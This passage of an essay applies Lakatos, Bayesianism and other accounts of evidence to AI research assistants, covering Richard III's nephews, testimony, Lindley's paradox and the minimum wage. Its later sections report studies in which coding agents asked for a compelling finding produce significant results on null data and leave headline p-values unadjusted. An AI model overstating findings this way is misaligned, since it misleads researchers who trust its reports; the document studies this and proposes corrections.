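The best-known objection to Lakatos is that he never says how long a programme may go without success. The philosopher Paul Feyerabend argued that without a time limit, nobody knows when to apply the standard, because a bad period may come just before a long advance. He also thought any limit would be arbitrary, asking in *Consolations for the Specialist*, "if you are permitted to wait, why not wait a little longer?"

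Any time limit shorter than about a century would have ended William Prout's programme in chemistry too early. In 1815 Prout, an English chemist, proposed that the atomic weight of every pure element is a whole-number multiple of hydrogen's. Chlorine's weight was measured at about 35.5. Prout's supporters blamed impure samples and kept improving their purification methods, but the figure didn't change, and by 1860 the Belgian chemist Jean Stas had concluded that the idea was baseless. After 1910, physicists found that ordinary chlorine is a mixture of two kinds of atom, with weights close to 35 and 37, which no chemical method of the time could separate.

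Lakatos's followers also misjudged a programme during his lifetime. In 1974 Peter Urbach, with Lakatos's encouragement, argued that the environmentalist programme, which attributes differences in average IQ between groups to their environments, was degenerating compared with its hereditarian rival. In 1987 James Flynn reported that average scores had risen greatly from one generation to the next, which heredity could not explain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the reversal embarrassing, although Lakatos's account allows a degenerating programme to recover.

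Lakatos replied that his rules are for appraising programmes, not for advising scientists what to work on. People may stay with a degenerating programme as long as they admit its poor record. Feyerabend answered that a standard that never requires anyone to stop is hardly different from no standard. The philosopher Nicholas Maxwell (2005) makes a related complaint in *Popper, Kuhn, Lakatos and Aim-Oriented Empiricism*, which is that Lakatos's method can show which of two programmes is better only long after the event.

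Lakatos's reply is more convincing for an assistant than for a scientist or a funding agency, because a user often wants only an appraisal of a programme's record. "This programme has made no successful new prediction in thirty years" is informative even if nobody knows whether thirty years is too long. But if the user asks whether to spend a career on the programme, the assistant must estimate its chances of success, and Lakatos gives no way to do this.

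Branahl (2024), in *Stagnant Lakatosian Research Programmes*, suggests a third category for programmes that are neither progressing nor degenerating. A programme is stagnant if it meets four conditions:

- Its researchers no longer regard the wait for empirical success as normal.
- No rival is making progress.
- Something outside the theory, such as the cost or reach of current instruments, prevents a test.
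- The problem is still important enough for people to work on.

Johannes Branahl is mainly concerned with fundamental physics, where some theories concern energies that no accelerator can reach. He sets no time limit because he thinks Feyerabend's objection would defeat any limit. Instead, he proposes asking why a programme has gone without success, which an assistant can often answer. For nearly three centuries after Copernicus, astronomers failed to see the small yearly shifts in the positions of stars that a moving earth implies. This failure was not a sign of degeneration, because their instruments were too weak to detect the shifts. The failure to find the predicted planet Vulcan was such a sign, because astronomers could look where it should have been.

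The assistant would withhold judgement on a stagnant programme and name the obstacle. The first and last conditions are weaker because they depend largely on the opinions of people in the field, who have reasons to keep the programme going. The assistant should give more weight to whether a rival is succeeding and whether a test is really out of reach.

### What an assistant would need

No published AI research assistant seems to use Lakatos's rules. The closest thing is a proposal by Krenn and Champion that researchers write such rules as policies and test them in simulated worlds. Building an assistant that follows Lakatos's rules would take at least three things that an ordinary chat with a language model doesn't provide.

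The first is a dated record of predictions. Each entry would state what researchers changed, what the new version predicted that the old one didn't, and what happened. For Newtonian astronomy, part of it might look like this:

| Date | Change to the belt | New prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1705 | Halley gives a comet a long elliptical orbit | The comet will return around 1758 | It returned |
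| 1846 | Unseen planet beyond Uranus | The planet's position in the sky | Found |
| 1859 | Unseen matter inside Mercury's orbit | Something visible near the sun | Not found |

The assistant would have to take a theory's predictions from documents written before the results. Otherwise it might rely on later accounts in which supporters describe a lucky fit as a prediction.

An assistant would also need a test for ad hoc changes, which rescue a theory without predicting anything new. If both versions of a theory can be written as programs, a scaffold can run them on cases nobody has observed yet and check whether the new version makes additional predictions. The GEAR framework already compares hypotheses in a similar way. Most theories are harder to write as programs, so a language model would have to list their predictions, and it might miss some or invent others.

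A new prediction isn't enough by itself. Supporters could add "and the price of tea will rise next month" to a failing theory. The new version would predict more than the old one, and the extra prediction might well come true. Lakatos avoids this by requiring changes to follow from the programme's positive heuristic. Looking for another planet is a natural next step for a theory of gravity in a way that forecasting the price of tea is not. An assistant would need some understanding of the field to judge whether a change meets this requirement, and counting predictions wouldn't be enough.

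Finally, the assistant would need memory across questions. If it starts afresh with each failed trial, it can't see that the theory's supporters have changed their excuse for the third time. Filbry and colleagues recommend that an AI scientist keep a record of its credences between chats, and the same file could hold predictions and their results. The AITRAP platform already does part of this by having agents register claims before the outcome is known.

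### A programme appraised by hand

People have applied Lakatos's method to current research without such tools. In *The neuroconnectionist research programme*, Doerig, Sommers and colleagues (2022) appraise the use of artificial neural networks as models of the brain. They identify the core as the idea that such networks are a good language for theories of how the brain computes. The belt contains the specific choices that researchers test, such as how a network's units connect, what data it learns from and what goal it is trained towards.

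One common criticism is that tiny changes to an image can make a network misidentify it, although people still recognise it easily. Doerig and colleagues conclude that current networks lack whatever makes human vision robust and that researchers should look for it, whereas a simple falsificationist would conclude that networks are false models of human vision. They judge the programme highly progressive after reviewing past projects and how those projects responded to challenges.

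The case shows that the method can guide an argument about a young field, but also that much depends on who applies it, since the verdict here comes largely from researchers who work in the programme. The core is also very hard to refute. A large enough network can imitate almost any pattern of inputs and outputs, so some network will fit nearly any finding about the brain. The verdict therefore has to depend on whether particular networks predicted findings before anyone observed them. An assistant could help by recording those predictions and those of rival approaches, since Lakatos counted a prediction as novel only if no rival also made it.

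### Predictions the model has already read

Lakatos first counted a prediction as novel only if it concerned something not yet known. This rule awkwardly kept Mercury's orbit from counting in favour of general relativity, because astronomers had known about it for decades. His colleague Elie Zahar proposed that a known fact should also count if the programme's core had not been devised to explain it, and Lakatos accepted the change. Einstein built general relativity to solve other problems, so Mercury's orbit counts as a success for it.

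Both versions are hard to apply to a theory that a language model proposes. The model's training data covers most known results in a field, so an apparent prediction of a published result may be recall. Zahar's version doesn't help much, because nobody can tell which of those results shaped the theory. With a human theory, an assistant can at least consult letters and drafts to learn what its inventor was trying to explain. The old-evidence problem for Bayesians has a similar cause.

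Hindsight also makes it hard to test whether a model can appraise research programmes. A current model asked to compare the proposals of Neptune and Vulcan as they stood in 1860 has been trained on texts written after astronomers learned that only Neptune exists. It may give the right verdict by repeating a textbook, which wouldn't show that it can judge a programme whose outcome is still open.

One remedy is to train a model only on text from before a certain date and compare its predictions with what happened later. Economists have trained small language models this way to test forecasts on past financial news without including later market results in the training data. The Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon'* (October 2026) reports a far more ambitious proposal from Demis Hassabis, a founder of Google DeepMind, to see whether a system trained only on what people knew in 1911 could derive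 general relativity. There is no result yet from this proposal.

Starting from that year would be hard but not impossible, because several pieces of the theory were already in print. Astronomers had measured the anomaly in Mercury's orbit, and Einstein had published his idea that gravity and acceleration have the same local effects. In 1911 he also predicted that the sun's gravity would bend starlight by about 0.83 arcseconds, roughly half the value he later derived from the finished theory. A system that reached the full value, about 1.7 arcseconds, would have made a novel prediction even by Lakatos's stricter definition. If it only reproduced the Mercury anomaly, the researchers would have to check that it hadn't adjusted its theory to fit.

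The researchers would also have to keep later knowledge out of the training text and the questions. A scanned book from 1905 may carry an introduction from 1950, and a question about curved space would give away the most important idea. There is also much less text from before 1911 than today's models learn from, so a failure might reflect too little training rather than a lack of ability.

Deriving general relativity would test whether a system can invent a theory. Researchers could test whether it can appraise programmes by training a model on text up to 1880, giving it the records of several programmes from that time, and comparing its verdicts with how those programmes fared. They would need many cases, including failures like Vulcan, because a model that labelled every programme progressive would do well on a list of famous successes. Researchers could also avoid training a new model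 by having current models appraise today's programmes, registering the verdicts with a date, and waiting for the outcomes. Those outcomes can't be in the models' training data, but some may take decades to become clear, as with Prout's programme.

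## How would the four accounts answer a question about the past?

Historians can't rerun an event, and much of their evidence is what people claimed about it. An assistant asked whether a drug works might suggest another trial, but it can't do that when asked whether Richard III ordered the deaths of the princes in the Tower. It can still say what the evidence supports, and the four accounts differ on how much that is.

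### The evidence about the princes

Edward IV of England died in April 1483, leaving two young sons, Edward V and Richard, Duke of York. By early July both boys were in the Tower of London and their uncle had taken the throne as Richard III, on the grounds that they were illegitimate. Dominic Mancini, an Italian who left London that month, wrote before the end of the year that people had seen the boys less and less often and then not at all. He reported a suspicion that Edward was dead but didn't know whether it was true.

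Richard had custody of the boys and a motive to kill them. He also never showed them in public, even when rumours of their deaths helped a rebellion against him that autumn. On the other side, their mother came out of sanctuary in March 1484 and entrusted her daughters to Richard, which is surprising if she thought he had murdered her sons. In the 1490s, Perkin Warbeck claimed to be the younger prince and won support at foreign courts.

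The most detailed account of a murder comes from Thomas More, who wrote about thirty years later. In his version, Sir James Tyrell organised the killings on Richard's orders and confessed in 1502. The Richard III Society's *Society Statement on upcoming Princes programme* points out that More wrote under Henry VIII, whose father had taken Richard's crown. In 1674 workmen found the skeletons of two children under a staircase in the Tower, but an examination in 1933 couldn't establish who they were.

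Two recent claims conflict. In 2023 the researcher Philippa Langley published documents from European archives, including a 1487 receipt for weapons bought for a son of Edward IV, and argued that both princes had survived. The historian Tim Thornton drew attention to the will of Margaret Capell, Tyrell's sister-in-law, who left her son a chain that had belonged to Edward V. The University of Huddersfield's *Research unearths more ‘Princes in the Tower’ mystery evidence for documentary* suggests that somebody may have kept the chain as proof of the murder.

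Thornton told History Revealed that the chain could have reached the Capells in other ways. After Edward lost the throne, for example, someone might have sold his valuables to rich Londoners such as Margaret's husband. The blogger medievalmatt adds in *A Damning Discovery* that Edward could have given the chain away himself. The find is also less new than the publicity implied. Murrey and Blue's *Princes in the Tower a damning discovery* (2025) reports that the will has been in print since 1826.

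### Why a later find can settle an old question

The philosopher Carol Cleland argues that scientists can test claims about the past as rigorously as they test general laws, though in a different way. *Historical science, experimental science, and the scientific method* (Cleland, 2001) starts from a difference between causes and effects. A volcanic eruption leaves ash, pumice, basalt and gas, and a geologist needs only a small part of this evidence to infer that the volcano erupted. Predicting an eruption is much harder, because the eruption depends on many conditions, any of which may be missing. Similarly, a criminal who wants to hide a shooting must remove every footprint, fingerprint and flake of skin separately, but could have prevented them all by not firing the gun.

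Because one event leaves many traces, researchers can list several rival explanations and look for what Cleland calls a smoking gun, a trace that one of them explains better than the others. Before 1980, scientists had blamed disease, climate change, volcanoes and a meteorite for the extinction of the dinosaurs. They then found a layer of iridium in rocks of the right age. Iridium is rare at the earth's surface but common in meteorites and deep inside the earth, so either a meteorite or volcanoes could have left the layer. Researchers also found quartz with a kind of damage that no known volcanic process could produce in such quantities, which favoured a meteorite. They still had to show that the dinosaurs had died out quickly at about that time.

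Thornton's chain is like the iridium without the quartz. An ordinary sale would explain it too, so it doesn't meet Cleland's definition of a "smoking gun", although National Geographic reports that the documentary that publicised the chain called it one. DNA from the skeletons would be a better test, because if the skeletons are the princes', the survival theory is wrong.

The philosopher Derek Turner objected in *Local Underdetermination in Historical Science* (2005) that an event can leave many traces but still not enough for researchers to tell what happened. In the case of the princes, even a perfect identification of the bones wouldn't reveal who gave the order. A spoken order leaves few traces outside people's memories, and if Richard gave one, the people who heard it died five centuries ago.

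### Counting witnesses

In *Our Knowledge of the Past* (2004), the philosopher Aviezer Tucker gives a Bayesian account of how historians use testimony. Historians first ask whether the agreement between several reports is more probable if the reports share an origin than if they arose separately. If it is, historians then ask whether that origin was the event itself or an earlier text or rumour.

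Suppose two writers name the same killer out of ten equally likely suspects. They would agree one time in ten if they were guessing, and nearly always if their accounts had a shared origin. The match therefore multiplies the odds of a shared origin by about ten. But it gives no reason to think that origin was the murder rather than a rumour, because writers who had heard the same rumour would agree just as often.

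The strength of testimony therefore depends heavily on whether the witnesses are independent. Suppose a claim has starting odds of 1:3, and three witnesses make it, each of whom is three times likelier to do so if it is true than if it is false. If they are independent, their testimony multiplies the odds by $3 \times 3 \times 3 = 27$, to 9:1, a credence of 0.9. If all three copied one source that is three times likelier to make the claim if it is true, their testimony multiplies the odds by only 3, to 1:1, a credence of 0.5.

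Even partial copying can remove most of the value of a second witness. Suppose each witness, acting independently, would speak with probability 0.6 if the claim is true and 0.2 if it is false, but half the time the second just repeats the first. Once the first has spoken, the second will speak with probability $0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.6 = 0.8$ if the claim is true and $0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.2 = 0.6$ if it is false. The second witness's testimony then multiplies the odds by about 1.33, instead of the 3 it would if the witnesses were independent.

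The sources on the princes probably overlap in this way. In January 1484 the chancellor of France told an assembly that Edward IV's sons had been murdered, but he may have relied on Mancini, who was in France by then. The chain and More's account may not be independent either. The Historical Association's *Sir William Capell and a Royal Chain* notes that the Capells had close ties to More's family. Those ties make it easier to believe that More had inside information, but they also mean his story could have grown out of family gossip about the chain.

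An assistant that searches the web for the chain will find a university press release, an archive's announcement, magazine articles and blogs, all of which depend on a single entry in a will. If it counted them as separate confirmations, it would become very confident without good reason.

### Four answers about Richard III

The table divides each assistant's short answer into what it would assert, what it would hedge and what it would leave undecided.

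| Account | Asserts | Hedges | Leaves undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falsificationism | No known evidence refutes the claim that Richard ordered the killings. | If he still held the boys alive that autumn, he should have shown them, unless he had a reason to hide them. | Whether he is probably guilty |
| Bayesianism | The boys disappeared while Richard controlled the Tower. | He probably had them killed, with a credence of about 0.8. | Nothing, though the figure depends on rough estimates |
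| Inference to the best explanation | Of the explanations considered, a killing on Richard's orders accounts for the evidence best. | He probably gave the order. | Whether Tyrell carried it out |
| Lakatos's research programmes | Neither the case against Richard nor the case for the princes' survival has clearly outperformed the other at predicting new finds. | The case against him has gained some support from the chain. | Whether he is guilty |

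The falsificationist assistant would reject the claim "Richard ordered both deaths, and both boys died in 1483" if evidence showed that one of them was alive in 1487. Langley's receipt doesn't show this, because people who supported an impostor would also have called him Edward's son. The assistant would recommend testing the bones, but would note that a match would refute the claim that the boys survived without testing who ordered their deaths.

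The Bayesian assistant needs numbers, and the ones here are invented. Suppose it starts with credences of 0.5 that Richard had the boys killed, 0.2 that they died in some other way, and 0.3 that they outlived him. It estimates the probability that he would neither show them nor explain their absence at 0.8 if he had them killed, 0.4 if they died in some other way, and 0.2 if they outlived him. Multiplying each credence by the matching probability gives 0.40, 0.08 and 0.06. Dividing the first product by the sum of all three raises the assistant's credence that Richard had the boys killed to 0.74.

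The chain could have reached the Capells through a sale whether or not Richard was guilty. If the chance of that is 2%, and his guilt adds another 2 percentage points for a possible route through Tyrell, the chain doubles the odds of his guilt and raises the credence to 0.85. If his guilt adds only 0.4 points, the credence rises to 0.77. In both cases, an assistant with an assertion threshold of 0.75 would accuse Richard because of the chain, although nobody can measure these probabilities. It should hedge and show its estimates so that a historian can change them.

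For inference to the best explanation, the philosopher C. Behan McCullagh set out criteria for historians in *Justifying Historical Descriptions* (1984). Together with accepted beliefs, a hypothesis must imply evidence that people can observe today. Compared with its rivals, it should also:

- explain a wider variety of facts
- make those facts more probable
- be more plausible given what historians already accept
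- need fewer new assumptions
- conflict with fewer accepted beliefs.

Finally, it must be so far ahead on these points that no rival is likely to overtake it soon.

Richard's guilt does well on most of these criteria. It explains the disappearance, his silence and the rebels' decision to back Henry Tudor, who had little hope of the crown if the princes were alive. Survival explains Warbeck and the 1487 receipt, but it needs further assumptions about where the boys lived and why nobody could prove who they were. The claim that someone else killed them has to explain why Richard didn't blame that person. Richard's guilt fails the final criterion, though, because it explains the behaviour of the princes' mother badly and the bones remain untested, so the assistant hedges. The true explanation is less likely to be missing from the list here than in physics, since few people could have reached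 the boys.

Cleland would probably prefer this assistant. In *Prediction and Explanation in Historical Natural Science*, she argues that hypotheses in the historical sciences gain or lose support mainly by how well they explain the evidence, not by what they predict. However, her examples come from natural science, where political loyalties don't shape the evidence.

An assistant that followed Lakatos would treat the two sides as research programmes. Whether the chain counts as a success for Richard's accusers depends on what "novel" means. The will was already in print, so the chain fails Lakatos's original requirement that a predicted fact be unknown. It does better under Zahar's version, because nobody devised the case against Richard to explain the chain. But nobody derived the chain from that case either, so it is a weak success at best. Langley's project did look for traces one would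 expect if the princes had survived, and found some, but her opponents can explain them as the work of impostors.

The Bayesian answer and the one from inference to the best explanation are more useful to someone asking whether he did it. The Lakatosian answer is more useful to someone choosing what to research, and the falsificationist answer to someone deciding whether to open the urn that holds the bones.

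### Should the assistant weigh who is speaking?

More's account shows why a historian must consider the source. If More would have blamed Richard with probability 0.9 had he been guilty and 0.6 had he been innocent, the accusation multiplies the odds of his guilt by only 1.5. The same accusation from one of Richard's friends would be much stronger evidence. More's sources matter as well as his motives. The University of Huddersfield's *More links between Richard III and Princes in the Tower mystery unearthed* reports Thornton's argument that More's account is credible because it names men whose families More knew.

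Language models already respond to the named source of an argument, but not under any clear rule. In *Epistemic Constitutionalism*, the philosopher Michele Loi (2026) reports 26 test conversations in which Claude Sonnet 4 or GPT-4o rated the strength of a policy argument from 0 to 1, usually first without a named source and then with several. Sonnet 4 rated an argument for keeping Germany's limit on public debt 0.65 with no source, but 0.60 when it was attributed to a leader of the Social Democrats, because the argument didn't fit the party's usual position. In another conversation, the rating of an argument for loosening the limit rose from 0.65 to 0.75 when the argument was attributed to Christian Lindner, a former finance minister known for opposing debt. This time, the model treated the surprising source as a sign that the argument was strong.

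Both responses can be reasonable. An unexpected source may mean that the attribution is wrong, or that the evidence was strong enough to overcome the speaker's interests. The model's responses include no explanation of how it chose between these readings. In eight conversations, the ratings didn't change.

Because earlier answers in a conversation can influence later ones, Loi followed this audit with a preregistered study, meaning that the design was public before the data came in. It collected 2,976 ratings from five chat models and one automated evaluator, each in a separate request. OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol gave these average ratings:

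| Argument | Attributed to CODEPINK, an anti-war group | Attributed to College Republicans | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| National security | 0.359 | 0.639 | −0.280 |
| Civil rights | 0.742 | 0.721 | +0.021 |

The effect of the source depended on the argument, since the two differences are 0.301 apart. A model that simply preferred Republicans would have favoured them by the same amount on both arguments. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 also showed such effects on some German and Swiss topics. GPT-4o and the evaluator showed only small ones, which doesn't prove that they ignore sources.

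Loi acknowledges that the study had no ratings without a named source, so it can't show whether CODEPINK's name lowered the score or the Republicans' name raised it. The study also didn't separate a poor fit between source and argument from other explanations, such as the source's expertise or familiarity. Loi read the models' written reasons for only five pairs of sources, chosen after the data came in, and a model's stated reasons may not be what produced its score. All the topics were political, so we don't know how large the effect would be for a medieval chronicle.

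### Ignoring sources or weighing them under stated rules

Loi sets out two ways to write an assistant's rules about sources. Under the "Platonic" approach, the assistant by default judges an argument without considering its source. Under the "Liberal" approach, which Loi prefers, it may weigh the source, but only under published rules that people can challenge and that treat all political sides alike. The name "Liberal" refers to this procedure, not to a political position.

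An assistant can rightly ignore the source of a proof, because anyone can check the proof. Ignoring the source would be a serious mistake for most history, because an assistant that disregarded who Mancini and More were, and how they could have known what happened, would have no way to compare their two stories. Loi proposes keeping three questions separate: whether the argument is sound, whether the source is credible on this subject, and whether the source really said it. The assistant must also base its expectations about a source on that source's record, not on a stereotype. GPT-6 Sol could then have doubted that CODEPINK wrote the national security argument without rating the argument's reasoning any lower.

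Loi's case against the Platonic approach is weaker when it includes fixed rules for weighing sources. Loi correctly replies that nobody can list in advance what every kind of speaker stands to lose by departing from an expected position, but a Bayesian assistant doesn't need such a list. In each case, it can estimate how probable the testimony would be if the claim were true and if it were false, and show both figures. The Liberal approach also allows two assistants with the same rules to reach different verdicts, which makes it hard to tell a reasonable judgement from a biased one. Loi leaves the standards for checking this to future work.

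### The US rule on historical accuracy

In July 2025 President Trump signed *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (White House, 2025), an order that tells US federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles. The "truth-seeking" principle requires models to prioritize historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and to "acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory". The "ideological neutrality" principle forbids them to slant answers towards ideological dogmas, and the order gives diversity, equity and inclusion as its example.

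The order is in force. The White House budget office's guidance, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (OMB, 2025), requires agencies to write the principles into new contracts and gave them until 11 March 2026 to update their procedures. It expires in December 2027 unless the office extends it. National security systems are exempt, but the guidance encourages agencies to apply the principles to them too. *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026) reports that a Pentagon memo of 20 October 2026 calls compliance mandatory and supplies model contract language.

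Privacy advocates at EPIC objected to separate draft contract terms from the General Services Administration, a federal purchasing agency, partly because the draft did not define the requirements behind the principles. The case of Richard III shows how much this leaves open to interpretation. The truth-seeking principle is a loose assertion rule, since it requires an assistant to admit uncertainty but doesn't specify how to measure it. It presupposes none of the four accounts, and all four answers about Richard would comply with it. But it assumes that an assistant can tell which information is reliable, so an assistant that always ignored its sources would struggle to follow it.

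## How would the four accounts handle a statistical analysis?

For a statistical question, an AI assistant often has the whole dataset, and can now search it in minutes and analyse it in any way. This can make the question look easier than a historical one, but the freedom also creates a difficulty, because the four accounts disagree about whether the way someone collected or searched the data affects what the data show.

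### The same tosses, two p-values

A researcher who suspects that a coin favours heads gets nine heads and three tails. The p-value is the probability that a fair coin would give a result at least this extreme, so it depends on what other results could have occurred. If the researcher planned twelve tosses, the results to count are nine, ten, eleven and twelve heads:

$$\frac{220 + 66 + 12 + 1}{4096} \approx 0.073$$

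If the researcher planned to stop at the third tail, the results to count are those in which the third tail takes twelve tosses or more. That happens when the first eleven tosses contain at most two tails:

$$\frac{1 + 11 + 55}{2048} \approx 0.033$$

With the usual cut-off of 0.05, the researcher rejects the null hypothesis that the coin is fair only if the plan was to stop at the third tail, even though the tosses are the same whatever the plan was.

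A Bayesian gets the same answer under both plans. If $\theta$ is the chance of heads, the likelihood is $220\,\theta^9(1-\theta)^3$ for twelve planned tosses and $55\,\theta^9(1-\theta)^3$ for stopping at the third tail. The 220 and the 55 cancel when the Bayesian compares one value of $\theta$ with another. Under either plan, the data are 4.8 times as probable if $\theta$ is 0.75 as if the coin is fair. An assistant that starts by treating all values of $\theta$ as equally credible ends with a credence of 0.95 that the coin favours heads.

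A falsificationist assistant that relies on error rates therefore has to ask why the researcher stopped collecting data, but a Bayesian one doesn't. Bayesians find it absurd that a private intention could change what twelve tosses show. Their critics point to researchers who test after every batch of data and stop as soon as the p-value falls below 0.05. With five equal batches, this raises the false-alarm rate from 5% to about 14%, and with no limit on the number of batches, a false alarm is eventually certain.

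Bayesians have a good reply. If the coin is fair, the chance that the tosses will ever favour a given rival hypothesis by twenty to one is at most 5%, however long the researcher continues. E-values give the same guarantee. But the assistant has to see all the tosses. If someone tests twenty coins and reports only the most lopsided result, a Bayesian also needs to know how they chose it.

### Lindley's paradox

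The statistician Dennis Lindley showed in 1957 that a significance test can reject a hypothesis that a Bayesian finds almost certain. Suppose a coin gives 501,000 heads in a million tosses. A fair coin would give 500,000 on average, with a standard deviation of 500, so the result is two standard deviations above that average. The two-sided p-value is 0.046, which is low enough to reject the hypothesis that the coin is fair.

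A Bayesian might start with a credence of 0.5 that the coin is exactly fair and spread the other 0.5 evenly over every chance of heads from 0 to 1. A fair coin gives exactly 501,000 heads in a million flips with probability about 0.000108. If the coin isn't fair, this prior makes every number of heads from zero to a million equally probable, so the probability of 501,000 is about 0.000001. The result is 108 times as probable if the coin is fair, so the credence that it is fair rises to 0.99.

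The p-value measures only how badly the fair-coin hypothesis predicted the result, whereas the Bayesian compares that hypothesis with a rival that predicted the result even worse because it spread its probability over a wide range of chances. If the Bayesian instead spreads the 0.5 not assigned to the fair coin only over chances between 0.49 and 0.51, the ratio falls from 108 to about 2.2 and the credence in a fair coin is 0.68. The conflict also grows with the amount of data. Sixty heads in 100 tosses is also two standard deviations from the average, but with the original prior it leaves the credence in a fair coin at 0.52.

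An assistant can avoid most of this trouble by reporting the size of the effect. Heads came up 50.1% of the time, which is good evidence that the chance of heads is slightly above one half. By Mayo's standard of severity, it is almost no evidence that the chance is above 50.2%. The remaining dispute is whether an effect of exactly zero deserves a large credence of its own. It may for a coin, but few economists believe that a minimum wage has exactly zero effect on employment.

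### Bayesian models that can fail a test

The American statisticians Andrew Gelman and Cosma Shalizi took a middle position in *Philosophy and the Practice of Bayesian Statistics* (2013). They use Bayes' rule to estimate unknown quantities within a model, such as a coin's chance of heads. But they don't assign a probability to the model itself, because nearly every statistical model is false in some respect. Instead, they try to refute it by simulating data from the fitted model and checking whether the real data look unusual by comparison. If so, they change the model. They consider this closer to Popper than to the usual picture of Bayesians accumulating support for theories.

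Suppose that the nine heads all came before the three tails. A model in which every toss is independent makes all 220 possible orders equally probable, and only two of them keep the heads together and the tails together. Such an order therefore has a 0.9% chance under the model, so something probably changed during the tossing. No posterior for the coin's chance of heads would reveal this, because it depends only on the numbers of heads and tails.

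The result of this check again depends on when the researcher planned to stop. If the plan was to stop at the third tail, the last toss had to be a tail. One of the 55 possible orders then has all the heads first, so the chance of that order is 1.8%. A Bayesian who follows Gelman and Shalizi therefore has to ask how the researcher gathered the data after all.

Their approach suits a research assistant, which can run such simulations easily. But each time the assistant revises a model after looking at the data, the data influence its choice, and enough such choices can produce a false finding.

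### New Jersey's minimum wage

In April 1992 New Jersey raised its minimum wage from $4.25 to $5.05 an hour, while neighbouring Pennsylvania kept the lower rate. Economists David Card and Alan Krueger surveyed 410 fast-food restaurants in the two states before and after the change. Average staffing, counted in full-time jobs, rose from 20.44 to 21.03 in New Jersey and fell from 23.33 to 21.17 in Pennsylvania. New Jersey's restaurants therefore gained an average of about 2.75 jobs relative to Pennsylvania's. This comparison, called difference-in-differences, relies on the auxiliary assumption that, without the wage rise, staffing in New Jersey would have changed as it did in Pennsylvania.

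An analyst still has many choices. The analyst can measure employment as full-time equivalents or as a headcount, with or without managers, can drop restaurants that left the survey or recode them, and can adjust for the restaurant chain, the type of owner or neither. Each choice is defensible, and together they can move a p-value across the 0.05 threshold.

Human researchers have always faced this temptation, but coding agents, which write and run analysis code on their own, make it much easier to try everything. Anthropic's *Coding agents in the social sciences* (2026) reports that 20% of 1,260 social scientists surveyed in February and March 2026 had adopted such agents.

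### Asking an agent for a compelling finding

Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026), in *Inference After Coding Agents*, tested what agents do with this freedom. They simulated 100 trials of an imaginary employment programme with 2,000 participants. Each dataset had nine outcomes, such as earnings and psychological distress, measured six and twelve months later, and the programme affected none of them. The researchers asked each agent for one "compelling, defensible finding" to motivate the team's next study, and let it choose the outcome, the participants and the details of the analysis.

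A test chosen in advance would give a significant result about 5% of the time. Claude Opus 5.5 reported one 54% of the time, Claude Sonnet 5.5 74%, GPT-6.1-Sol 88% and GPT-6-Luna 98%. Testing all 18 measurements and reporting the best would give a significant result about 60% of the time if the measurements were independent, so the two GPT models must have searched more widely, for example among subgroups.

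The code was sound. In a related simulation, programs that GPT-6-Luna wrote gave significant results on only 4% to 6% of new datasets with no effects. The error came from choosing the analysis and testing it on the same data. Three of the agents adjusted nearly all their significant results for the number of tests they had run, but the p-value they gave for the headline finding was never adjusted.

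### Replaying the agent

An agent, unlike a human analyst, can start again with no memory of what it found. Gunsilius and colleagues use this to measure how much its choice depended on the result:

1. The agent analyses the full dataset and reports an analysis with p-value $p$.
2. A program draws many random subsamples of the data and runs the agent's code on each. It sorts them into a favourable group, where the p-value is $p$ or lower, and an unfavourable group.
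3. Fresh copies of the agent receive the original prompt and one subsample each.
4. The researchers count how often the copies choose the same analysis again. Call this share $a_1$ in the favourable group and $a_0$ in the unfavourable one.

The corrected p-value is

$$p_{\text{corrected}} = \frac{p\,a_1}{p\,a_1 + (1-p)\,a_0}.$$

If the agent chooses the analysis equally often in both groups, the p-value stays the same. The formula comes from Bayes' rule, but its probabilities are frequencies of the agent's behaviour, so a falsificationist can use it without assigning a credence to any hypothesis.

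They also gave GPT-6-Luna Card and Krueger's data and asked for the most statistically compelling finding it could justify. It reported that the wage rise added 2.97 jobs per restaurant, excluding managers, with a p-value of 0.025. Copies of the agent chose this analysis again in 12.6% of favourable subsamples and 7.2% of unfavourable ones. The corrected p-value is

$$\frac{0.0252 \times 0.126}{0.0252 \times 0.126 + 0.9748 \times 0.072} \approx 0.043.$$

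Because the number of replays was limited, the true correction could be larger, and the upper bound of 0.052 is just above the usual cut-off.

In the simulated trials, the correction removed most of the false findings but also missed some real effects. The table shows how often three methods gave a significant result for GPT-6-Luna's trials, using up to 240 replays for each analysis:

| Method | No effect | Programme raises employment by 6.2 points | By 9.6 points |
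|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's own p-value | 98% | 100% | 100% |
| Test of employment chosen in advance | 5% by design | 79% | 99% |
| Test corrected by replay | 2% | 49% | 88% |

With more replays, the corrected test's false-alarm rate was 5.1%.

The method assumes that the agent describes its analysis accurately and writes code that does what it describes. The agent must also choose the analysis often enough for the replays to find it again, but in 19 of 99 simulated trials they never did. It must favour significant results about as strongly in small samples as in large ones. The mathematical guarantee applies when each subsample is a small fraction of the data, but the minimum-wage subsamples had 150 of the 410 restaurants, so the figure of 0.043 is less reliable than it looks. The correction also does not account for a human who changes the prompt after seeing a disappointing answer.

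Counting the tests an agent ran is a poor substitute for replaying the agent. GPT-6.1-Sol tried 26 analyses of the minimum-wage data and adjusted for all of them, which raised its p-value from 0.027 to 0.70. Replaying the agent gave a p-value of 0.053. On subsamples of the same data, the agent counted anywhere from 6 to 194 tests, so the size of the adjustment depended on which subsample it happened to analyze.

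### Stable estimates and changed verdicts

Two studies from June 2026 make coding agents look more reliable, at least for calculations. In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026) had Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex each test 20 times whether immigration reduces public support for social policy. Most of the agents' estimates were close to those of human teams who had worked on the same data. Telling the agents that the researcher opposed immigration changed their methods but not their overall estimates or verdicts.

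An explicit instruction to look for supporting results, by contrast, raised the share of Claude Code's runs that declared the hypothesis supported from 10% to 90%, although its estimates hardly changed. The agent needs a rule for turning estimates into a verdict, such as requiring four of six to be negative and significant, but under this instruction it tended to leave the rule out. With neutral instructions, an average run fitted 53 models, and about a fifth of the results were negative and significant, so an agent without a rule could usually find a result to cite as support.

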